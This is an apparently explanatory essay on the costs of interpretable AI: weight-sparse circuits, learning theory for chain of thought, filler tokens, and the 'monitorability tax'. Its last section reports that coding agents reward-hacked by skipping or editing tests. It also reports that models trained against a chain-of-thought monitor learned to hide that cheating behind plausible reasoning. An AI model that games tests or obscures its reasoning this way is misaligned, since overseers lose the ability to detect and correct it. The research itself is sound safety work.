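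So far this is weak evidence that language models reduce the computation needed to search for trees. SPLIT also beats CART, and does so in seconds on an ordinary processor. Being competitive with non-greedy methods suggests that the language model finds trees about as good as those that ordinary search already finds. A fair comparison would also count the computation that the language model uses. The clearer benefit is that language models need less labelled data. With only a handful of labelled examples, many trees fit equally well. No search algorithm can identify which of them will hold up on new cases, but a language model can use its knowledge of what the columns mean to do so.

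A language model that proposes candidates may have a greater search advantage for free-form programs than for rule lists. Branch and bound works for rule lists because some of a list's errors can be counted before the list is finished, which is often impossible with a half-written program. But the model can only help where its training is relevant. In the samples that encode a graph-colouring problem, the features have no meaning for it to use, so it would face the same search as any other algorithm.

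## Sparse circuits: training cost and capability

A short tree or rule list can handle a table with named columns, but it can't write a Python program. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a network with so few connections that a person can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They report that these networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary dense networks of comparable capability. Only part of that increase resembles the added difficulty of proper learning.

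### Training with a thousandth of the weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with eight layers, on Python code. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts every weight as usual to improve the model's predictions of the next token. The program then keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one entry in 1,000 is not zero. A zeroed weight can return if the optimiser later makes it large enough.

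Training starts with a dense network, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero falls gradually over the first half of training. A milder limit allows about one in four activations to be nonzero.

Even a sparse model has far more connections than any one behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes, each a single number that the model computes at every position, and edges, the nonzero weights between them. The search removes a node by freezing it at its average value. It continues as long as the remaining circuit can reach a set loss on the task, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

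### The circuit that closes a quotation

In one task, the code contains a string that opened with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind, so it marks where the string began. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
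2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide which position to attend to and the second to decide what to copy from there. At the end of the string, it therefore copies the type of the opening mark. A positive number makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

The two neurons and the attention head's channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could find a circuit this clean just by reading the weights. Other circuits are messier, such as the one that tracks how deeply a list is nested. It uses six channels with 283 edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217 edges.

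That second circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. A circuit that merely happened to give the right answers on the original task would probably not have led to this prediction.

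### How capability and circuit size trade off

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The wider network has more possible places for the same number of connections, so it can express more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections for a person to follow. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost capability by training a much larger matrix that is almost entirely zeros.

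Gao and colleagues could not scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues think such models will probably never be as capable as the best dense ones.

### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

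Gao and colleagues discuss several causes but do not say how much each contributes. Some arithmetic gives a rough idea.

**Hardware.** Graphics processors multiply matrices in large blocks and can't skip the zeros scattered through them. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the processor does 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result. Even if a sparse model with a million nonzero weights were as capable as a dense model with a million weights, at that sparsity it would take about 1,000 times as much computation, so hardware alone could account for a difference of that size.

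These processors also have general-purpose units that can skip zeros. On an Nvidia H100, those units perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the units that multiply blocks. The general-purpose units should therefore be faster once fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below about one in 100. If the time they take is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, this suggests they would be ten times faster than the block units at one in 1,000. Special chips might do better, but Gao and colleagues argue that they could never match dense hardware, because the wiring that routes each weight separately takes up space on the chip.

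Each layer needs three matrix multiplications of about the same size in a training step. One computes the layer's output, another passes the error signal back, and the third calculates how each weight should change. Sparse weights can make the first two faster. The third has to cover the zeroed weights too, because training is still searching for which weights to keep and might bring any of them back. Even if the first two took no time, training would still take about a third as long. Running the model requires only the first, so better software could speed up running the model much more than training it.

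This third multiplication resembles the extra work of a proper learner. The final network must be sparse, but nobody knows in advance which connections it should contain, so the algorithm has to keep evaluating the ones it has excluded. The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight. When Gao and colleagues discarded most of these averages to save memory, the models trained noticeably worse. Many neurons also stopped activating, and the researchers believe their method explores the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. A better algorithm might remove some of this extra work.

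**Lost capability.** Some of the factor may remain even with perfect hardware and a perfect search, because the best network with a million nonzero weights may predict less well than the best dense network that takes the same compute to run. Nobody knows how large this part is, or how well the best sparse network can predict. A sparse model's measured loss reflects both the limits of sparse networks and any failure to find the best one, just as a greedy decision tree's accuracy reflects both the limits of trees and any failure to find the best tree.

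Researchers have also tried to avoid these drawbacks by working from dense models. Gao and colleagues link a sparse model to an existing dense one through trained "bridges". *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a way to extract circuits without training a sparse model.

### Why networks with room to spare are easier to train

A developer who may use more neurons than the task needs is an improper learner. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives an extreme case of how the extra neurons can help. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The learner gives the hidden neurons random input weights and never changes them. Each example then produces a list of 1,000 hidden values, and because the neurons are nonlinear, probably no list is a weighted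 sum of the others. In that case, some set of output weights fits every example exactly, and the learner can find it by solving 1,000 linear equations. By contrast, training even a single neuron can involve exponentially many local minima, points where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

A network this large would fit random labels just as well, so it would probably predict badly on new examples. Livni and colleagues take this case only as a sign that training may become gradually easier as networks grow. Size doesn't help with everything, since hardness results based on cryptography extend even to networks with a single, wide enough hidden layer.

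Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and keep computing dense updates throughout training, although the final network must be sparse. Gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights helped a great deal, which suggests that allowing more of them early in training is useful. But in some experiments, a schedule that imposed most of the sparsity within the first few steps reached a similar final loss, so a long dense phase may not be essential.

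### A proved penalty for sparse answers

There is a proof that fast algorithms pay for having to return a sparse answer in a much simpler setting, linear regression. The learner sees n examples of

y = Xθ + noise,

where X holds d attributes for each example and at most k entries of θ are nonzero. A lender might predict losses from 10 of 100 recorded attributes, for instance. Trying every possible set of 10 means fitting about 17 trillion regressions. If the noise has variance σ², this exhaustive search achieves a prediction error of about

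σ²k log d / n,

whatever the attributes look like.

The lasso is much faster. It penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero, and the lender can then keep the k largest. Apart from constants, its guaranteed error is the one above multiplied by 1/γ². The number γ is close to zero when a few attributes nearly cancel one another, as when two columns record almost the same thing.

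Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan proved in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) that no fast method can do substantially better on the worst datasets if it must return at most k nonzero coefficients. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. With γ = 0.01, the error is about 10,000 times what exhaustive search would achieve, ignoring constants. Because error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, n, this is like keeping only one in 10,000 examples. On such datasets, a lender limited to fast algorithms loses accuracy because the search is hard.

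The theorem doesn't cover methods that may return a dense answer. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015), a follow-up by the same researchers, points out that the ordinary lasso can beat the bound because its answer can have more than k nonzero coefficients. But allowing a dense answer probably doesn't remove the whole difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (Buhai, Ding and Tiegel, 2024) gives evidence that fast methods need roughly k² examples whatever form their answer takes, provided d is at least that large. With k = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 examples, while exhaustive search needs about 460, again ignoring constants.

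The regression results show that requiring few connections can by itself make learning take much more computation. They don't predict how much more a language model would need, because a transformer has many layers and its data are not chosen to make learning hard.

### Finding a circuit, and trusting it

After a sparse model is trained, its circuits still have to be found, and finding the smallest one can be another hard search. Suppose a network outputs yes whenever at least one of its hidden neurons is active. The smallest circuit that still outputs yes for 100 given examples is the smallest set of neurons that includes an active one for every example. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard even if each neuron responds to only three examples. Zhang and colleagues used the same three-example version to prove their theorem about regression. In *The Computational Complexity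 of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many questions of this kind about simple networks are intractable, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

Gao and colleagues used a heuristic that learns which nodes to keep, running it 256 times with different settings for each model and task. They then spent about a day interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely.

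A small circuit that performs the task may not be the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tested whether the pruning method could find circuits that weren't there. One task required the model to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

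Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many pruning runs found circuits that almost always failed when the genders were the same.

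Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. These experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks freezing may give more faithful circuits, but with that method even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues found that removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. If faithful circuits are much larger, the extra computation improves legibility less than the 16-fold figure suggests.

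Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and asked whether a short description could say when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places it named recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The strictest test required this to hold reliably across ten new samples of text:

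| Model | Share of nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a clear difference, but about 85% of the remaining connections in the best model still have no reliable short description. Some may have effects too small to describe.

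### Cheaper constraints

Limiting how many neurons are active at once hurts performance far less than limiting the connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying layer width and the number of neurons each layer could activate per token. Cutting that number from 64 to 8 raised the loss by only about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide would offset this.

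That figure compares sparse models with one another. The model that Korznikov and colleagues studied most closely activates 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer, and it predicts text about as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. Matching the dense model therefore took layers eight times as wide, and the sparse model must still compute every neuron's value to find the largest eight. Its neurons were much easier to describe. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about whether a passage would activate it, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing. But each neuron still has a full set of connections, so knowing when it activates doesn't explain how the network computes its activation.

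*Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies a similar constraint to a model that matches images with captions. It reports comparable performance with 14% more parameters in the part that processes images. Memory became the bottleneck because the sparse representation is 72 times as wide as the original.

A concept bottleneck instead makes the model express its internal state as named concepts before it produces an output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model often loses accuracy if its output can depend only on these concepts, because the list omits information the task needs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser version, used in Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B. Just before the output, Steerling-8B represents its state as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 named concepts,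 three times as many unnamed concepts that it learned by itself, and a remainder that nobody interprets.

The reported overhead is small. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, because the rest of the network grows faster. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the layer and found a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. But those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

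Madsen and colleagues tried removing the uninterpreted remainder so that every prediction would go through the concepts, but they put it back because the model lost too much capability. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the contributions to each prediction. An ordinary dense transformer computes those concepts, so a reader can see which concepts made a word more likely but not how the model computed them.

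## Why written intermediate steps can make learning cheaper

A chain of thought can help a learner in two ways. Writing lets the model do more computation before it answers, and any worked steps in the training examples contain information that the final answers lack. A model that writes readable steps may therefore be easier to train than one that writes only its answers. Proper learning offers neither benefit, because requiring a form such as a short rule list or a sparse network only limits what the learner may output.

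### More steps than the layers allow

Suppose a transformer is given a list of 1,000 rearrangements of five cups in a row and must work out where each cup ends up. If it answers at once, it has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. It could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, turning 1,000 into 500, then 250, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements and twenty for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can perform. A model that can write intermediate steps can instead write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, which is easier because it only has to handle one rearrangement at a time.

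Complexity theorists describe this limit with the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Theorists widely believe the cups problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this.

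Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing, depending on how the number of steps grows with the input length n:

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with working memory of about log n bits |
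| About n | At least everything a finite automaton can do, including the cups problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows rely on simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step, so t steps take t tokens. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there.

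These results are about idealised transformers, whose internal numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The constructions that show what writing makes possible also assume that each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that each layer may normalise just part of its input. The upper limits in the table don't need these last three assumptions.

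If the precision is fixed, the limit without writing is even tighter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which has no majority gates. With T written steps, they can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, provided the lists of numbers representing tokens grow slightly with the input. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on rearrangement problems like the one with the cups and on two other tasks that seem to need many sequential steps. Writing greatly raised accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

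The number of steps matters even when it is already large. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. The theorem ignores constant factors, so if readable text takes twenty tokens to record what a private shorthand could record in one, the same problems remain solvable in principle but take twenty times as many tokens. However, a reader who insists on short reasoning may make some problems unsolvable.

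Writing out intermediate steps can take a lot of computation even when their number grows only as a low-degree polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a quadratic number of steps is enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million written tokens.

### Parity on eight bits

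Results about expressive power show that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Parity lets us study learning separately, because a transformer can compute it without written steps. Li and colleagues found that a single layer is enough in practice. Any benefit of written steps on this task must therefore come from making parity easier to learn.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, illustrate the task with eight bits, of which four matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of those four bits are 1, and the learner doesn't know which four they are. Suppose they are x₂, x₃, x₅ and x₈. A worked example shows the parity of each pair before the answer:

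| Input x₁…x₈ | Parity of x₂ and x₃ | Parity of x₅ and x₈ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01101100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 00111011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01100010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that sees only the answers can't tell when a guess is nearly right. If all inputs are equally likely, a guess that includes three of the four bits matches the label half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of them. A computer can try all 70 possible sets of four bits out of eight, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 bits out of 64.

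With the partial parities shown, the learner can work out one step at a time. The first partial parity depends on two of the eight bits, so there are 28 pairs to try, and with enough examples only the right pair fits them all. The second depends on two of nine earlier values, which gives 36 pairs, and the answer depends on two of ten, which gives 45. The total is 109 checks, more than the 70 needed without the partial parities. But the same method takes fewer than 100,000 checks for 64 bits.

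Gradient training can use the same regularity. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) write each bit as +1 or −1, so a partial parity is the product of its two source bits. Multiplying the partial parity by those two bits always gives +1, which adds up to 10,000 over 10,000 examples. For any other pair of bits, the products mostly cancel and typically total about 100 or −100. The gradient therefore clearly identifies the right pair. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer trained on slightly more than d² examples, where d is the number of bits, can learn every step in a single update. They designed the network for this task, with attention that depends only on position and a built-in function that turns a sum of two bits into their parity.

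Without the partial parities, the gradient is almost the same whichever bits matter, and small errors in computing it can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki proved that no method relying on such gradients can learn the task in polynomially many updates when the number of examples is exponential in d. Their result is much weaker for realistic amounts of data. Ignoring constants, it establishes a gap between training with and without the partial parities only above d¹¹ examples, or about 10²⁰ for 64 bits, and the gap is small just above that threshold.

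This difficulty is specific to gradient methods. Each labelled example is a linear equation in d unknowns, which represent whether each bit matters. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, finds the right bits from about d examples in about d³ steps, or roughly 262,000 steps for 64 bits.

Wies and colleagues proved a more general result. They first showed that a simple recurrent network can learn parity in polynomially many updates if it sees the partial parities, then extended this to every function in P. A circuit with polynomially many gates can compute any such function, so the worked steps can list the gates' outputs, each of which depends on only a few earlier values. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these functions can't be learned from answers alone in polynomial time by any algorithm.

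The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of each step's chance of error when the earlier steps are correct. With 31 steps and a 0.1% chance of error at each, that is at most 3.1%. But each step must depend on only a few earlier values, because the bound on training grows exponentially with their number. A worked solution that goes from 32 relevant bits to the answer in one line would not help.

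### What a worked step is worth

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, treat the question more generally. An unknown rule reads the text so far and produces the next token. Applying it T times gives a chain of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner sees either complete chains or only prompts and answers, and in both cases the test is whether it gets new answers right. The table gives the number of examples needed when there are two possible tokens and the rule comes from a class of VC dimension d, leaving out the factors for accuracy and confidence:

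| | Steps shown | Only answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, Joshi and colleagues | At most about d log T | At most about dT, and some classes need that many |
| Later results | About d | Almost any growth rate from constant to linear in T, depending on the class |
| Computation, when each step is easy to learn | Polynomial | Not polynomial for some classes, under a standard assumption |

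*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves the later result for answers alone. It also proves that when the steps are shown, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. One of its constructions shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a rule generates a fixed sequence of 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 secret bits. Each prompt is 1 to 1,000 zeros long, with all lengths equally likely, and the rule continues the sequence from there for 1,000 steps. The answer to a prompt of t zeros is therefore secret bit number t.

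A learner that sees only answers discovers one secret bit per prompt. To get 90% of new prompts right, it must have seen about 80% of the prompt lengths, since it can guess right on half of the rest. That takes about 1,600 examples. If the learner also sees the steps, one prompt of t zeros gives it all the secret bits up to number t. One prompt longer than 900 zeros is then enough, and 46 examples have a 99% chance of including one.

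The gap in computation can be much larger. Joshi and colleagues analyse a rule that computes each new bit as a linear threshold of the last d bits. When the steps are visible, every chain of T tokens provides T labelled examples of the same threshold, and linear programming finds weights that fit them all in polynomial time. When only the answers are visible, on the order of d² examples still contain enough information to learn the rule. But no polynomial-time learner can use them, whatever form its hypothesis takes, if shallow threshold circuits are hard to learn, as they are if RSA is secure. This is because one threshold, applied repeatedly, can simulate a whole circuit of thresholds gate by gate.

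Joshi and colleagues found no difference between proper and improper learning in this setting. Their successful learners output a rule from the given class, and their impossibility results hold whatever form the learner's output takes. Later work found a small difference in the amount of data needed. If a learner picks any single rule consistent with the worked examples, the number of examples it needs can grow with log T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a method that removes this factor but is far too slow to run.

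*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the same result with a majority vote among rules trained on random resamples of the data. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 99% confidence, the formula gives 18 rules, so generating each token takes 18 times as much computation. The paper then shows how to replace the vote with a single rule of the prescribed form, trained with extra unlabelled prompts but no additional worked examples.

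All this theory simplifies how people reason. It assumes that each prompt has one correct chain, whereas a theorem usually has many valid proofs. It also assumes that the next step is easy to learn. Hanneke and colleagues point out that the next symbol may be much harder to predict than the final answer. A mathematician's choice of which lemma to try first is a plausible example.

### Supplied steps and demanded steps

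So far, the comparison has been between learners that see worked steps and learners that don't. A legibility demand requires any steps the model writes to be readable, but it doesn't provide those steps. In the 64-bit parity task, a developer could require a model to write 30 readable partial parities before its answer. The model would still have to discover which bits to combine, and if it were trained only on final answers, the requirement wouldn't help it do that.

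Kim and Suzuki ran almost exactly this comparison. They trained four versions of their transformer on 100,000 examples of the 64-bit task, with 32 relevant bits. All four produced intermediate values before answering, and they differed in what training told them about those values:

| Earlier steps the model built on in training | What training checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Only the answer | Learned nothing |
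| Its own | Every step | Learned some steps, but never the answer |
| The true ones | Every step | Solved the task |
| Its own, with later steps blocked until the earlier ones became informative | Every step | Solved the task |

The model in the first row had as much room for intermediate steps as the successful ones, but it failed because it wasn't trained on what those steps should be. Kim and Suzuki also proved that the approach in the last row works in about one update per level of the tree of partial parities, or about five updates for 32 bits. The model writes its own chain in that approach, but training still compares each step with the true one, so the model doesn't discover readable steps by itself.

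None of these proofs requires the intermediate steps to be readable. The tokens that simulate a Turing machine would mean little to most readers, and the partial parities would be just as useful in a consistent secret code. Learning gets easier because someone shows the learner the true intermediate values, each of which follows simply from earlier ones. Readability matters indirectly, because people can only write out steps that they understand. Human text contains a vast number of worked solutions, so a language model trained on it gets those steps without anyone having to write them specially.

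Those solutions leave out a lot, however. Hanneke and colleagues contrast seeing only a mathematician's polished proofs with also seeing the false starts and abandoned approaches, and most published mathematics offers only the polished version. Supplying more takes resources. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers a learner that can ask for the state of a computation at any step, where each question uses a fixed amount of resources. It shows that such a learner can ask fewer questions than the computation has steps if it generates part of its own supervision.

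Once developers reward a model only for correct answers, it may find steps that no person ever wrote. Requiring legible steps then rules out some of these. The best accuracy achievable with readable text cannot exceed the best achievable with any text, so the requirement starts to resemble proper learning. It could still make the search easier by keeping the model close to the human reasoning it has already learned, much as a restricted hypothesis class can reduce the data needed. The theorems about worked steps don't show which effect is larger, so they don't guarantee that learning will stay easy when the chain of thought must be readable.

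### Dots in place of words

When a model does better with a written chain of thought, the extra computation may be what helps, rather than the words, because each added token gives the network another position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, known as filler tokens.

In their main task, the input is a list of multi-digit items, and the question is whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For instance, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With 12 items of three digits each, a small transformer scored 100% when it had dots before the answer. Without the dots, it scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as many passes through the data.

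A row of dots can help here because the work divides into parts that don't depend on one another. Twelve items form 66 pairs. The network can add up one pair at each dot's position, and the next layer can check whether some third item completes it. But dots can't store the result of one step for the next step to use, as written tokens can. With any polynomial number of dots, a transformer remains inside TC⁰. If theorists are right that the cups problem lies outside that class, no such row of dots will let a fixed transformer solve it for lists of every length. For long sequential tasks, the model has to put intermediate results into its tokens or feed its activations back in some other way, though those tokens don't have to be readable.

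Learning to use the dots was difficult. Pfau and colleagues succeeded by training on a mixture of examples, half with dots and half with written sums of pairs. When they trained on dots alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as with no extra tokens. They also tried more natural written reasoning, which checked one digit at a time and kept only the triples that still qualified. In eight of nine runs, models trained on this reasoning gained nothing from dots, because each step depended on earlier results and so could not be done in parallel. In this experiment, the model learned its hidden computation from legible worked steps that could be done in parallel.

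Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens, but larger models have since begun to benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open-weight models chained equations such as "a = 51, b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?" Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. When the task was to add two remembered facts, however, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on addition.

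Someone reading the dots learns nothing about the calculation, but the intermediate values are still in the activations. Brauer and colleagues converted the activations at the filler positions into lists of likely words and numbers, then had a language model pick out the intermediate values, which it did correctly 82% to 94% of the time. These tasks have only a few intermediate values, and the researchers knew what kind of value to expect.

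## The cost of keeping a chain of thought readable

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before each answer. The models mostly write in ordinary language because they first learned to write from human text. In experiments so far, keeping the chain of thought readable has reduced accuracy only slightly. The larger drawbacks are that developers may have to leave a training signal unused and that the model uses extra computation whenever it runs. Researchers call both a monitorability tax, although the first gives up performance in training and the second raises running costs.

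The simplest demand is that a model reason in the intended language. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, tended to mix languages during reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language, and reported a slight loss of performance. A model can't earn more of this reward by leaving out a step or an intention, so the reward does little to encourage hiding and is less risky than one that depends on the content of the reasoning. But it also does nothing to make the reasoning text complete.

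### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task properly. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to watch for reward hacking while training a frontier model to write code. The frontier model had found two hacks that worked almost everywhere: quitting before all the tests had run, and raising an error that skipped them. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could see the model's reasoning and actions, but only 60% when it could see just the actions.

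A monitor this good could also supply a penalty during training. Baker and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a less advanced agent that had to repair code until all the tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it. A solution counted as cheating if it passed only because of those edits. One version of the agent earned its reward whenever the tests passed. The other also had to avoid being flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that read only the agent's reasoning.

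The second agent wrote more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor caught almost none of this cheating, though it had caught nearly all of the first agent's. In a typical case, the second agent proposed sensible fixes in its reasoning and named files to check, then changed a test to make it pass.

In this first sense, the monitorability tax is the extra genuine solutions that a developer gives up by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. Its size depends on how long training lasts and how else the developer could use the monitor. Baker and colleagues also used the monitor after training, to reject flagged solutions and make the agent try again, up to 32 times. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor still produced more genuine solutions than the agent trained without it, and cheated no more. From about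 a quarter of the way through, much more of its cheating got past the monitor, while the other agent's rate of undetected cheating stayed low. But by the middle of training, the agent trained without the monitor cheated so often and so openly that it frequently produced nothing acceptable in 32 attempts.

To train against the monitor briefly and stop before the model starts hiding its cheating, a developer would need a way to count cheating without relying on the monitor. Baker and colleagues had one because they had designed the task around a hack that a program could detect, but most real tasks have no such check. They therefore suggest that it may be safer to leave the reasoning unrestricted. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI still aims to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and plans to report monitorability results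 for its future frontier reasoning models.

### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can fail

The same penalty can help at first and do harm later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest repair passes the tests 30% of the time, while editing the tests always works. The monitor flags every hack the agent writes about and nothing else, and a flagged hack gets no reward. The average reward is then 0.3 for an honest attempt, 0 for an open hack and 1 for a silent hack. At the start, the agent almost always writes about a hack before attempting it, so training mainly replaces open hacks with honest attempts. But once the agent happens to try a few silent hacks, training reinforces them most.

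Penalizing the text of a chain of thought may change what the model writes without stopping it from cheating, because the cheating depends on the whole network. Rewarding reasoning that looks sound has the same weakness, since an agent can write such reasoning and then ignore it.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this pattern in one of the company's own training runs. The run was small, put pressure on the model's thoughts, and was not part of any production model. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while hacking terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests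 that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, 46 silent and 80 open. Someone who counted only the open ones would conclude that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, even though it had risen by 26%.

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising only bad outputs can still make the reasoning less informative, in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each token depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces a countermeasure for each effect, and in two of its three settings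 these made the model easier to monitor than regular training did, with task performance as good or better.

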